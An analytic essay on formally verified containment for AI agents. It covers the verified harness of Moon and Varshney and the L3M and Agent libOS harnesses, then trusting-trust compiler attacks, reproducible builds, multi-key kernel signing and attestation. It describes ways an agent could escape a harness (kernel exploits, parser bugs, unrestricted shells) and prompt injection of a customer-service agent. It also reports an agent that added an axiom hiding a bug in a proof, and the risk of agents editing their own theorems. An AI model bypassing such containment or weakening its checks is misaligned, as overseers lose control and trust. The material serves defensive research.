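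This specification passed all three gates. The resolution gate checks only syntax and types. The other two check whether the proof as a whole has any content, and it did because it also included structural facts, such as the length of the history matching the number of steps. Removing those facts breaks the proof even if the rule about tools has no content. To catch the problem, a gate would have to examine each rule separately.

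Vacuous specifications are an old problem in formal verification. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) recounts a report by Beer and colleagues on hardware verification at IBM. In the first round of verification, about 20 percent of the formulas were typically true for trivial reasons, and such results always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment.

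Specifications that language models write for ordinary programs have similar weaknesses. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a function that switches the case of letters and leaves other characters unchanged. A model wrote a specification that allowed any result for capital letters, and the verifier accepted it. The verifier also accepted an empty specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) therefore recommends reporting separately whether the verifier accepted the program, whether the specification is properly attached to it, and whether the specification has the intended meaning.

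Moon and Varshney suggest an extra check that every rule applies to something in at least one reachable state. This would have caught the empty `tool_calls` field. But the specification also left the list of file reads unchanged, which was harmless because the workflow never reads files, so someone would still have to judge which empty fields matter.

Altering the workflow instead of the proof might work better. *P³* (2026) rates a specification partly by how many changes to a program's behaviour it rejects. If someone deleted the document check from the workflow, the workflow would probably still satisfy the specification written without the barrier, which would expose the gap directly.

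Another method is to state the important consequences of a policy and prove them separately. *Tether* (2026) does this for a policy that controls an agent's actions, proving seven invariants by induction for sequences of any length. Some of its checks test whether secret data can reach the agent's context, the text that its model reads. This method helps people find mistakes in a long policy, but they still have to choose the right invariants.

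### Whether a more capable AI weakens the guarantee

*Containment Verification*, Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars' announcement of a talk by Moon, claims that the proof applies whether the AI is "narrow, general, superintelligent, aligned, misaligned, or adversarial". This is true of the theorem, because a more intelligent AI can only choose a different sequence of actions, and the proof already covers every sequence. Tests such as ARYA Labs' 704 refused attempts don't.

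The claim is less secure for a deployed system. Suppose that the policy forbids every effect people want to prevent. Write $V$ for the event that the agent causes a forbidden effect, and $B$ for the event that it causes any effect outside the modelled interface. If the deployed loop behaves as modelled, a forbidden effect can occur only outside the interface, so

$$\Pr(V) \le \Pr(B)$$

The theorem puts no upper limit on $\Pr(B)$, which probably rises with the agent's capability because a more capable agent is more likely to find existing bugs in the code. Moon and Varshney argue that the match between the model and the running program is a property of ordinary code and does not weaken as AI improves. This is true in the sense that connecting a more capable agent adds no new bugs to the code.

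Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail to show that sandboxes lack a proof. This flaw in the Linux kernel remained undiscovered for nearly a decade and gives an ordinary program full control of the machine. A verified harness that runs on Linux also depends on that kernel, so an agent that can run its own code on the machine can use such a flaw to bypass the harness.

The harness also depends on unverified code of its own. A parser converts the model's text into a value of type `Action`, and a small connecting program passes this value to the verified loop. Programmers have to write such connecting code by hand, according to Dafny's reference manual. The parser is an obvious target because its input comes directly from the AI. If a bug made the parser execute part of that text, the agent could act without requesting an action.

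PocketFlow's usual design makes effect exclusivity hard to achieve. According to the *Node* page of PocketFlow's documentation, nodes are ordinary Python code that can read files, query databases and call remote services. A node chooses the next action only after doing this work. If the nodes keep that access, a verified loop controls their order but not what they read or send. A developer would have to route all the nodes' outside effects through the loop, then use isolation below the harness to block every other route.

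Moon and Varshney likewise recommend combining a verified harness with a sandbox, though their ranking of methods says sandboxes offer test-based guarantees at best. This is fair for Firecracker, but seL4's integrity theorem also covers everything an untrusted program might do. A proved kernel like this could in principle provide much of the effect exclusivity that their corollary assumes.

### What a shell does to the guarantee

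Suppose that the operator in the earlier example adds the shell, `bash`, to the list of tools. The agent then calls `bash` with the command `cat /home/ana/key.txt`, which prints the forbidden file. The harness allows the call because `bash` is on the list. The event is a call to a permitted tool and the list of file reads doesn't change, so the invariant still holds. The theorem therefore remains true even though the agent has read the file.

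The interpreter problem recurs here with actions instead of programs. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that allowing a general shell reduces the guarantee to whatever the shell itself permits. The policy could also restrict the shell's arguments, but this works only for commands simple enough to analyse.

Coding agents normally have access to a shell. *ActPlane* (2026) points out that one tool call in harnesses such as Claude Code or Codex can run arbitrary scripts and touch many files. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes agents' possible actions as unbounded, since agents combine tools while they work and can visit any web address. The documentation for Agno, an agent framework, warns that its coding tools can run arbitrary shell commands. By default, Agno checks the file paths and shell arguments visible to it, so it would be unable to check a path that a script assembles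 while running.

The approach works much better for agents with narrow jobs. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that follows malicious text in a tool's output and bills a price difference to an attacker's gift card without asking the customer. LEANGUARD's gate refuses the call because the customer hasn't confirmed it and the card isn't on the customer's account. Each of the agent's actions has a clear meaning and a few arguments, so people can write a policy that covers the important harms. *LEANGUARD* also proves that the gate's decision procedure matches a separate definition of the policy.

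Nobody has yet shown how well containment verification works for larger interfaces. Moon and Varshney expect the number of cases in the proof to grow with the number of kinds of action, and name LangChain as a next target. The proof also fixes those kinds in advance, while many harnesses change their tools during a session. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) models several such changes in a harness called Pi, such as a planning mode in which the agent can read files but not write them. A fixed type can represent this mode with a switch in the state, because the write action still exists and the harness refuses it. Adding a new kind of action, however, changes the type `Action` and so requires a new proof. An operator can avoid a new proof by adding new tools to the list by name, but the theorem then covers only whether the agent may call a tool, not what the tool does.

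## Letting an agent write tools without gaining permissions

Unlike Moon and Varshney's harness, Amazon's L3M harness checks the code of each new tool, so that an agent can write its own tools without getting new permissions. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Agents write their tools in Lean too, so the same type checker can examine the harness and everything the agents add to it.

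Their rule is "Capability grows; authority does not." "Capability" here means what an agent can accomplish, not an unforgeable token, which is the term's technical meaning. An agent can search a thousand files much faster by writing a program than by reading them one at a time, but the program doesn't give it access to any new files.

Eisenach and colleagues assume that attackers can take over the model. In an attack called prompt injection, a web page, e-mail or file contains instructions that the model then follows. L3M's main defence limits what a hijacked model can do, even if no one notices the hijacking.

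### From the operator's grant to a system call

An agent's permissions start with a grant, a record with a separate entry for each kind of permission. For example, entries specify which network hosts the agent may contact, which branches it may change in Git (the version-control system in which L3M stores its state), and whether it may create other agents. An operator could grant an agent access to one project and no network.

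1. L3M records the grant in a ledger that ordinary agents cannot write to.
2. When the agent starts, L3M creates one token for each permission in the grant. The file token lists the agent's folders and the Git token lists its branches. There is no network token.
3. L3M selects the tools that these tokens cover. Each tool has a footprint, which lists the effect classes it uses. An effect class is a group of operations on one part of the outside world, and each operation takes a token as an argument. The web tool uses the class `NetEffects`, so L3M leaves it off the list of tools that the model sees.
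4. The model asks to write a file in the project. The file tool accepts only paths of a type whose values cannot lead out of the agent's folders, so a path that climbs out through two dots never becomes a valid call.
5. The provider, the trusted code that makes the system call, checks the path against the token again. It also refuses symbolic links.

The last two steps close the gap that `StartsWith` may have left in the PocketFlow policy.

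The arrangement fails if code can forge a token. Lean lets a module keep a type's constructor private, so other modules normally can't create values of that type. A program called the sealing linter checks for ways around this restriction every time someone builds L3M. It examines the code after Lean has translated it, so renaming a forbidden function doesn't hide it. The linter also rejects file writes, new processes and other direct uses of the operating system outside a short list of modules.

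### One program, three checks

Programmers often mark unfinished work with the comment TODO. Suppose the agent writes a program, `todos.lean`, that counts these comments in a project's files. Saving the program is an ordinary edit. The next time the agent starts, L3M runs three checks on the program, called the seal, the type and the surface. If the program passes, the model gets a new tool called `Program_todos`.

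The seal restricts what the file may contain. Before Lean can check a program's type, it has to translate the source into a simpler core language. This step, called elaboration, can run code from the source, so L3M checks before elaboration that the file is a single expression of a permitted form. The file may not contain tactics, for example, which are small programs that Lean runs to construct proofs. After elaboration, L3M checks the functions and constants that the program uses. They may not be unsafe, run native code, construct tokens or rely on axioms beyond Lean's standard three.

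The type limits the program's effects. In simplified form, the program must have the type

$$\forall m:\; \text{operations}_F(m) \to \text{tokens} \to \text{text} \to m(\text{text})$$

Here $F$ is the footprint the program declares, and $m$ is the environment that carries out its effects. The program takes text and returns text. Because it must work for every possible $m$, it can't use Lean's ordinary file or network functions, which belong to one particular environment. It can affect the outside world only through the operations for the classes in $F$.

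The TODO counter declares only `FsReadEffects`, the class for reading files. If the agent adds a line that fetches a web page but leaves the footprint unchanged, Lean reports a type error and the program never runs. The `fetch` operation belongs to `NetEffects`, so it isn't available to the program.

The surface check compares the footprint with the agent's tokens, as L3M does for built-in tools. The table below shows what happens to four versions of the program. The host `example.org` is invented.

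| What the program does | Declared footprint | Agent's tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts TODO comments | Read files | Files | The model gets the tool |
| Also fetches a web page | Read files | Files | Type error |
| Also fetches a web page | Read files, network | Files | Valid program, but the model doesn't get the tool |
| Also fetches a web page | Read files, network | Files, network for `example.org` | The model gets the tool, which can contact only `example.org` |

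The program in the last row could include the project's source code in its request to `example.org`. L3M limits where an agent can send data but not which data it sends, and Eisenach and colleagues stress that limiting authority does not guarantee secrecy.

As with proof-carrying code, the program's author supplies the evidence, which in this case is a program with the right type. The method also resembles using a scripting language without network operations, except that each program gets its own restricted language. Sealed programs cannot call a model, run a shell or build other software. A sealed program could still interpret instructions from a data file, but those instructions could use only the tokens the program already has.

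### Why a child agent cannot start with more than its parent

An agent may create child agents if its grant allows it. The parent requests a grant for the child, and the harness compares this request with the parent's grant, which it reads from the ledger. The harness refuses the request if any entry is wider than the parent's. The parent can't influence the comparison because it can't edit the ledger.

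A descendant's grant can extend beyond the grant at the top of the tree, even if every child's grant lies within its parent's. This is because a child also gets access to its parent's own branches, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list. Eisenach and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that the top grant is the limit, and prove a corrected theorem in which the limit is the top grant plus the branches and mail permissions that belong to each ancestor.

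L3M compares a child's permissions with its parent's only when the child starts. It compares any later grant with the permissions of whoever issues it, so a grandparent can give the child a permission that the parent lacks. The theorem about the whole tree allows for this, but it doesn't cover grants that a person changes by hand.

Parents also lend their children a budget, measured in calls to the model. If the parent's limit is $p$, the children get $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and the parent has $p'$ left to use, then

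$$c_1 + \dots + c_n + p' \le p$$

If a parent has 100 calls and lends 30 to one child and 50 to another, it can use at most 20 itself. The proof covers a single round of lending, not the loans and repayments of a whole session.

### Separating writing, approving and running

Many processors can enforce a rule that no page of memory is both writable and executable, so that an attacker who writes data into memory can't run it as code. Eisenach and colleagues apply the same idea to agents by having one party write code, another approve it, and a third run it.

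The simplest case is a Makefile, a file of commands for building software. An agent may edit it, but only a person can approve it. Approval stores a hash of the Makefile, the files it includes by name and the scripts its commands call. As in the signing example, any later edit to these files withdraws the approval. The agent could presumably still change what runs by editing an unhashed file that an approved script reads instructions from.

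Larger builds can use two agents. The builder writes and compiles the program but has no permission to run it. The runner can execute the compiled program but cannot change it, and can write only to a fresh output folder. A download stage first fetches public packages without access to the private source code. The later stages, which handle that code, have no network access.

A malicious instruction that reaches the builder can make it write harmful code, but someone has to hand that code to the runner before it executes. Compiling is also risky because build commands and compiler plugins run code of their own, so the build stage needs a sandbox even if the builder never runs the finished program.

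The same approach can limit leaks. Suppose one agent can read private source code but has no network access, and a second agent has network access but can't read the source. The first sends the second a question of exactly $k$ bytes, and they have no other contact. However much the second agent sends to the outside, its messages can reveal at most $8k$ bits about the source, or 1,600 bits for a 200-byte question. Schneider showed that a monitor cannot enforce a complete ban on leaks, but an operator can limit their size by controlling the only channel. L3M supplies the separate grants but doesn't yet enforce the fixed message length or rule out other channels, such as the timing of messages.

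The operator has to set up both two-agent arrangements, but L3M enforces some separations for every agent, including the rule that no agent can issue itself a grant.

### What the operator has to trust

The trusted computing base of L3M consists of:

- Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, and Lean's compiler;
- six small C files that make the system calls;
- the Linux kernel;
- the helper programs Git, tmux, unshare and timeout;
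- a fixed list of certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites;
- the model provider's interface, though not the model's output;
- the ledger of grants and the settings stored with it;
- the person who writes the first grant and answers requests for review.

Linux is by far the largest item. L3M's type rules keep an agent's programs from making arbitrary system calls, which should make flaws in Linux harder to exploit.

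L3M also has to trust Lean's elaborator, because a hostile program could do damage during elaboration, before the kernel has anything to check. For ordinary proofs, people don't have to trust the elaborator because the kernel checks its output, as members of the Lean community explained in *Is elaboration part of trusted code?* (Nowak, 2025).

The proof checker itself has had bugs. L3M's paper names Lean 4.32.0. In July 2026, the next two releases each fixed a flaw that let a malicious program make Lean's kernel accept any statement as proved, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* and *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*. A researcher found the first flaw with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The flaws probably don't affect L3M's published theorems, because exploiting them requires a deliberate attack on the checker. Both attacks also need code that runs inside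 Lean while it processes the source, which the seal is meant to keep out.

The compiled program also depends on Lean's runtime. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error in this runtime, found while testing a verified compression program. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1 (2026-04-14)* reports a fix for a memory error of this kind, and L3M uses a later version of Lean.

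### What is proved and what is argued

Eisenach and colleagues proved properties of individual checks in the code L3M runs, rather than a separate model of it. They state that no theorem covers a whole session. Moon and Varshney proved a property of every possible run, but only for a model of a very small loop.

| Subject | Proved | Not proved |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The path check rejects any path that climbs out of the agent's folders | Linux and the provider handle symbolic links correctly |
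| Tokens | L3M creates no token at start-up that the grant doesn't allow | No code can forge a token |
| Child agents | A child's grant lies within its parent's at creation | Limits still hold after a person changes a grant |
| Sealed programs | Every constant that a program names directly is on the permitted list | Malicious source can do no harm while loading |
| Undo | L3M can restore a file's old contents, if Git returns the bytes it stored | Git returns those bytes |

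The gap for sealed programs is the most serious because agents extend themselves through sealed programs. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a manual page, distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to exploit the system. An operator has to treat a hijacked agent as malicious. L3M relies on its checks and on tests to stop harmful source at this stage. Comparator, a tool for checking untrusted Lean proofs, also relies on an operating-system sandbox, according to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index. A similar sandbox around L3M's loading step would keep a mistake in the seal from exposing the whole machine.

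An operator can also let agents work on L3M's own source code. A change that makes one of the theorems false won't build, but an agent could edit the theorem along with the code, which is the same problem as letting an agent edit its grader. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend that someone other than the optimising agent control the specifications and check which assumptions each new proof uses.

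### Which actions need review

Tokens determine what an agent may do. A separate rule determines which of its actions need review, based on whether the tool is "tame", meaning that L3M can reverse its effects or a token limited their reach in advance. Editing a project file is tame because L3M saves the old contents first. Sending changes to a Git server can't be undone, but it is also tame because the operator chose the server. A tame action is therefore not necessarily harmless.

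A shell command can't be reversed and isn't limited by a token, so by default another language model reviews it. The reviewer calls the command safe or objects to it, and may suggest a safer alternative. The agent can then keep the command, switch to the alternative or withdraw the command. If the agent keeps a command that the reviewer objects to, it gets one more chance to argue for it. L3M asks a person only if they still disagree. This saves people's attention for cases where it may matter, since users approve about 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to research that Eisenach and colleagues cite.

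### What the restrictions cost on Terminal-Bench

Eisenach and colleagues measured the cost on Terminal-Bench 4.0.0, a benchmark that gives an agent a container and an instruction, then tests the final state of the container. They chose 37 tasks on which a public Claude Code run had taken a median of an hour or less. Every setup used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts per task, each limited to 75 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reviewer.

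In the table, the last three columns give averages over successful attempts.

| Setup | Tasks solved within three attempts | Model calls | Tokens, millions | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, permission checks off | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 | 24.6 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 | 25.4 |
| L3M with a shell, reviewed, unresolved disputes approved | 40.5% | 100.9 | 12.10 | 30.4 |
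| L3M with a shell, reviewed, unresolved disputes rejected | 43.2% | 107.3 | 12.81 | 28.1 |
| L3M with tame tools only | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 | 21.6 |
| L3M with tame tools only, no agent-written programs | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.17 | 24.5 |

Eisenach and colleagues conclude that tame tools can do about two thirds of what the shell can, since 27.0 is 65 percent of 41.7. The number of successful attempts is a less favourable measure, with 18 for tame tools and 34 for the shell, or 53 percent. The tame version also solved fewer than half as many tasks as Claude Code, 10 compared with 22. Some of the gap with Claude Code isn't due to permissions, because L3M also did worse when both had a shell. The researchers attribute this to a harness they haven't yet tuned.

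(A score of 41.7 percent is impossible with 37 tasks. It equals 15 out of 36, so one task is probably missing from that row.)

The benefit of letting agents write their own tools is much less clear. The score rose from 24.3 to 27.0 percent, a difference of one task. Five of the 18 successful tame attempts used a program the agent had written, but the agent might have succeeded without it. Successful attempts also took more model calls when programs were available, although programs are meant to save calls. This comparison is rough because the two sets of successful attempts differ. The prompt also didn't encourage agents to write programs. Still, the experiment shows at most that self-extension works under these rules, not that it is useful.

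Review nearly doubled the number of model calls. Reviewing a command took about 2.6 extra calls and typically 8.6 seconds. The success rate hardly changed, and the reviewer judged about 90 percent of commands safe in the end. Agents switched to a safer alternative in about 6 percent of cases and withdrew the command in another 2 percent. In 2.4 percent, the two models still disagreed, and a person would have had to decide.

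The benchmark measures useful work, so these figures don't show whether the reviewer would catch an attack. No experiment in the paper tested L3M against a hijacked model, and the case for L3M's security rests on the theorems and the arguments that connect them.

### Agent libOS

Eisenach and colleagues name Agent libOS as the system closest to theirs. Yingqi Zhang's *Agent libOS* (2026) first described it in June. The system separates what an agent can see from what it may do. An agent can load new instructions, write tools, copy itself or discover remote services. Doing so changes the actions it knows how to request, but not its permissions over existing files, accounts or services.

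L3M and Agent libOS differ mainly in when they check a program. L3M examines a program before it runs and rejects it if its type is wrong. Agent libOS lets an agent's TypeScript program start, but the program can contact the runtime only through the `libos.syscall` function, and the runtime checks each request. The agent must hold a capability for the action, the action must fall within the current task's limits and the budget, and the policy or a person must allow it. A person's approval cannot replace a missing capability.

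Agent libOS also tracks where data came from and how sensitive it is, and checks these labels before data leaves. It could therefore stop a program from sending private source code to a server that the agent may otherwise contact. L3M has only a design for such a feature. However, Agent libOS has no machine-checked proofs. Its trusted computing base includes the Python interpreter, the database, the host's operating system and the runtime itself, and Zhang says it isn't a kernel-grade sandbox.

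In the main test, Agent libOS passed all 33 tasks, with no unauthorised effect in 119 cases. Zhang wrote the system, the tasks and the simpler systems in the comparison, and the test program is part of the project's repository. The tasks followed fixed scripts that attempted both permitted and forbidden actions, and no language model took part.

The figure of 119 counts the effects that actually happened, all of which were authorised, not the attacks that failed. The three simpler systems give a better indication of the number of attacks, since they ran the same scripts and each let 20 unauthorised effects through. Agent libOS also refused none of the 119 permitted actions.

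Zhang also removed some protections one at a time. Removing the rule that copies of an agent get reduced permissions led to one unauthorised effect, and removing the separation between agents' stored data led to two. Removing the approval check at the point of action led to none, so these 33 tasks provide no evidence that this check prevents unauthorised effects. Showing how well each protection works would require more tasks that depend on it.

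A smaller test used a real language model on four kinds of job, three times each. In one, the agent had to issue a partial refund through a web page while ignoring an instruction planted by a customer. All 12 runs were safe and completed the job. This shows that the agent can do useful work under the restrictions, but 12 runs with one model provide little evidence of how well the system would withstand a determined attacker.

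## How a fixed kernel can still be changed or undermined

A containment kernel can be out of the agent's reach and still fail. An altered compiler may have changed it before anyone installed it. Its owners may have to replace it, the processor may not enforce its decisions, and the people who hold its signing keys may approve the wrong thing. It also has no effect on computers that don't run it.

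### What a compiler can add

An operator who reads all of a kernel's source code still hasn't read the program that runs. A compiler translates the source into machine code, and an altered compiler can insert code that isn't in the source. Thompson (1984) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that reading the compiler's source as well doesn't solve this problem.

Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, began with a harmless example. C programmers write `\n` for the character that starts a new line. The C compiler is a C program, and its source defines `\n` as `\n`. The character's number appears only in the compiler's executable, which passes it on to the next executable when someone recompiles the compiler. To add `\v`, the vertical tab, a programmer has to write its number, 11, into the source and compile it once. The programmer can then replace the 11 with `\v`, and from then on only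 the executable contains the number.

A malicious change can survive in the same way. Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled Unix's login program. A second alteration made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled its own source. He then removed them from that source, but the altered compiler still inserted them when it compiled the clean version.

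Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they don't trust, and that assemblers, loaders and the processor's microcode could carry the same attack. According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, he never released his compiler. Its users noticed only a bug that made it grow by one byte at every recompilation. Attackers do target build tools. In 2015, a counterfeit copy of Apple's development software put malicious code into more than 4,000 iOS apps, by one security company's estimate, although that code did not reproduce itself.

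### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's defence, which he calls diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to test the first. Write $s$ for a compiler's source code, $A$ for the executable that supposedly came from it, and $T$ for an unrelated compiler. Write $c(s, X)$ for the file that results from compiling $s$ with $X$. In the simplest case, where $A$ is supposed to have compiled itself, the test has three steps:

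1. Compile the source with the unrelated compiler: $B_1 = c(s, T)$.
2. Compile the same source with the result: $B_2 = c(s, B_1)$.
3. Compare $B_2$ with $A$, bit for bit.

$B_1$ will normally differ from $A$, because different compilers translate the same source into different machine code. But if $A$ is unaltered, both programs behave as $s$ specifies, so they must produce the same output from the same input, and $B_2$ is identical to $A$. If $A$ contains Thompson's alteration and $T$ doesn't, $B_2$ and $A$ differ.

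The unrelated compiler can be slow, buggy or even malicious, provided that its flaws don't affect this test. The defender can choose it after the attack, or write a new one, so an attacker would have to corrupt every plausible choice in advance. Wheeler proved the method correct under stated assumptions, including that the compiler always produces the same output from the same input. He also tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a Lisp compiler that he knew was corrupted.

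Passing the test shows only that the executable matches its source. People still have to read the source, because it can contain unwelcome behavior too. Wheeler gives the example of a 2016 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that added usage-reporting code to the programs it compiled.

Truly unrelated tools are also hard to find. Developers tested a small compiler called GNU Mes on three Linux distributions and got identical files each time. Wheeler welcomed the result but thought it added only limited confidence, because all three tests used versions of GCC and many of the same libraries.

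### Rebuilding everything

Reproducible builds extend the comparison from compilers to all software. A build is reproducible if anyone using the same source and tools gets exactly the same file. Independent people can then rebuild a published kernel and check that nobody altered it between the source and the download. Small details can prevent a build from being reproducible, such as tools that write the current time into their output.

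Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2025), in *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, reported that in late 2023, 95.2 percent of the packages in one Debian release and 75.8 percent of those in Arch Linux were reproducible. No large distribution required reproducibility then. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian had begun to block new packages that a designated rebuilding server can't reproduce, as well as existing ones that stop being reproducible. Gevers (2026) added in *Re: bits from the release team* that maintainers can request exceptions. The rule's value depends on the rebuilders, and Drexel and colleagues found that there were too few, most of them run by one project.

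Rebuilding also fails to detect a corrupted tool that every rebuilder uses. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, by Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), demonstrates this with `strip`, a small utility that removes unneeded information from finished programs. They altered one copy of it in the NixOS distribution's bootstrap seed, the set of ready-made programs used to build everything else. All the source code stayed clean, but the attack altered 3,790 of the 3,791 programs in the graphical installer that they could start from a command line. The exception was Firefox, whose build skips `strip`. Every package still built, and no functional test failed.

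Malka and colleagues conclude that diverse double-compiling would miss such an attack, because it varies the compiler but uses the same `strip` on both sides of the comparison. That is correct if the tester does use the same `strip`, but Wheeler requires every program used in the test to be free of relevant alterations. The result is better read as a warning that an operator has to vary more than the compiler. The attacker also needs to replace a program in the seed, which few people can do.

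The most thorough remedy is to shrink the seed. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes how this Linux distribution builds more than 22,000 packages starting from a 357-byte program, which a person can read in full. People still have to trust the Linux system the builds run on and an additional program of about 25 megabytes that directs the first builds.

A proof about machine code, like the one for xv6, avoids much of this. But the proof checker is also a compiled program, and whoever built it could have altered it. Checking how one proof checker was built is still much easier than checking how every kernel it verifies was built.

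### When AI writes the kernel and its proof

Diverse double-compiling works because an attacker is unlikely to have corrupted both compilers. Code review has traditionally relied on a similar independence between the writer and the reviewer, which is weakened if one AI model does both jobs.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the lines of code merged into production in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work. The figure covers the whole codebase, so it doesn't show how much of the company's security software Claude wrote. But a company whose agents write most of its code would need a deliberate rule to keep them from writing their own sandboxes.

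A Claude reviewer also reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a useful result, since those bugs had already got past the company's engineers. It also means that the reviewer would have missed about two thirds of them. If three reviewers each missed two thirds independently, all three would miss

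$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 \approx 30\%$$

of the bugs. Three copies of one model that overlook the same things would still miss 67 percent. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, so there will be pressure to replace it with more automated review, which is where this difference matters most.

A proof checker provides better independence because it doesn't share a language model's blind spots. It determines whether a theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms. The checker accepts axioms without proof, so a proof that depends on a false axiom can pass. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that an agent working on one xv6 function changed the kernel's code and added an axiom that hid a bug the agent hadn't noticed. The project's automatic build therefore lists the axioms that the main theorem depends on, and someone has to read the list.

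The checker also can't determine whether the theorem guarantees anything useful, as the empty `tool_calls` rule showed, or whether the hardware model is accurate. Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested their model by running short programs on an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor, then proving that the model allowed each result they saw. These tests provide independent evidence that further proofs about the model could not, though they cover only the cases tried.

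They have since moved the whole development from Rocq to a second proof assistant, Lean. This resembles Wheeler's method, because a false theorem would now have to get past two different checkers. That helps, given the flaws found in Lean's checker in July 2026. But both versions rest on the same idea of what the kernel should do, so neither checker would catch a mistake in that idea.

An AI could write a containment kernel and its proof without anyone having to trust the AI, provided that people choose the theorem, read its definitions and axioms, and get the proof checker from another source. If a model also writes the theorem and another copy of that model approves the wording, the verification is hardly independent of the model.

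### Flaws in code that nobody can change

The most literal way to make a kernel immutable is to put it in read-only memory at the factory. Apple does this with the boot ROM, the first code an iPhone runs, which checks the signature of the software that starts next. In September 2019, a researcher disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of nearly every iPhone model from the 4S to the X. Someone with physical access to the phone could use the flaw to start software Apple hadn't signed. Apple could fix it in new chips but not in the phones people already owned.

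The flaw was in the code that lets a computer restore a broken phone over a cable, which Apple needed so that owners could repair the rest of the software. A containment kernel in read-only memory would have the same problem, because any code complicated enough to help with repairs can contain mistakes.

Designers can instead make the kernel replaceable, but then whoever controls the replacement process controls the kernel. The usual compromise is a tiny loader in read-only memory that only checks and starts the kernel. The loader can never change, so it has to be correct from the beginning, and its small size makes it realistic to prove it correct.

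The loader also has to refuse old signed versions of the kernel that have known flaws. It does this with a rollback counter, which serves the same purpose as the signed list's version number, except that the hardware only lets the counter increase. The counter is often stored as a row of tiny fuses that burn out one at a time, so the number of fuses limits how many times the operator can raise it.

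The operator also has to decide who may sign. With one key, one theft is enough to replace the kernel. Suppose instead that five people in different organisations each hold a key, and that the loader requires signatures from any three. Write $K_i$ for the five public keys, $s_i$ for the signatures, $k$ for the new kernel, $n$ for its version number and $n_0$ for the counter. The loader's rule is

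$$\text{accept}(k, n) \iff \big|\{i : \text{Verify}(K_i, (h(k), n), s_i)\}\big| \ge 3 \;\wedge\; n \ge n_0$$

If version 7 turns out to have a flaw, the repair goes as follows:

1. The developers publish the source of version 8. Each key holder builds it separately, and they compare hashes, which requires a reproducible build.
2. Each holder who approves signs the hash and the version number, using a device that the agent cannot reach.
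3. The loader counts the valid signatures. Two signatures from the same key count once.
4. With three or more, the loader starts version 8.
5. Once version 8 has run properly, the loader raises the counter from 7 to 8. Version 7 will never start again, despite its valid signatures.

The delay in step 5 matters because if the counter went up first and version 8 then failed to start, the machine would have no usable kernel. If a problem appears later, the holders can sign the old code again as version 9.

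Now suppose, purely for illustration, that each key has a 5 percent chance of being stolen and a separate 5 percent chance of being lost, independently of the others. For three keys out of five, the chance that a thief gets enough is

$$10(0.05)^3(0.95)^2 + 5(0.05)^4(0.95) + (0.05)^5 \approx 0.12\%$$

| Signatures required | A thief can replace the kernel | The owners can no longer repair it |
|---|---|---|
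| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Requiring all five signatures makes theft very unlikely but leaves more than a one in five chance that nobody can ever fix the kernel. Requiring three of the five keeps both risks low, but only if the keys are independent. If there is a 1 percent chance that all the holders' signing devices share an exploitable flaw, the risk of theft rises from 0.12 percent to about 1.1 percent, and adding more holders with the same device wouldn't reduce it much.

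The Unfireable Safety Kernel doesn't yet require several parties to approve a policy, so an operator who signs a harmful one can get it accepted. Dobrin and Chmiel say they plan to add this requirement. Outsiders with the public key can detect the misuse afterwards.

A kernel's rules can also change while its code stays the same. The Unfireable Safety Kernel's list of network routes is fixed at compile time, but a helper program can change some of the rules while the kernel runs. If a route's list of patterns is empty, the kernel allows everything on that route. Dobrin and Chmiel restrict who can make such changes, but it would be safer for an empty list to allow nothing.

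### Checking what a machine has loaded

An operator who rents computers in a data centre can't see which kernel they run. Measured boot keeps a record. Before each piece of start-up software runs, the previous piece computes its hash and sends it to a security chip. The chip combines the hash $m$ with the contents $r$ of a register:

$$r_{\text{new}} = h(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Here $\|$ means joining two strings of bits. Software can add to this record but can't set the register to a value of its choice, so a program can't erase the evidence of what loaded before it.

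Remote attestation lets an operator read the record from elsewhere. The operator sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs that number and the register's value with a private key that is meant never to leave the chip. Because the number is new each time, a machine can't replay an old answer. The operator then compares the register's value with the one the approved kernel should produce.

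Attestation works best when a machine must pass it before it can proceed. If the operator sends the key to a model's encrypted weights only after the machine passes, a machine with the wrong kernel can't run the model. In Dobrin and Chmiel's system, a background program checks the hash of the running kernel's image against a signed list and raises an alarm if the hash isn't on it. This check is weaker because the wrong kernel may already have approved something before the alarm is raised.

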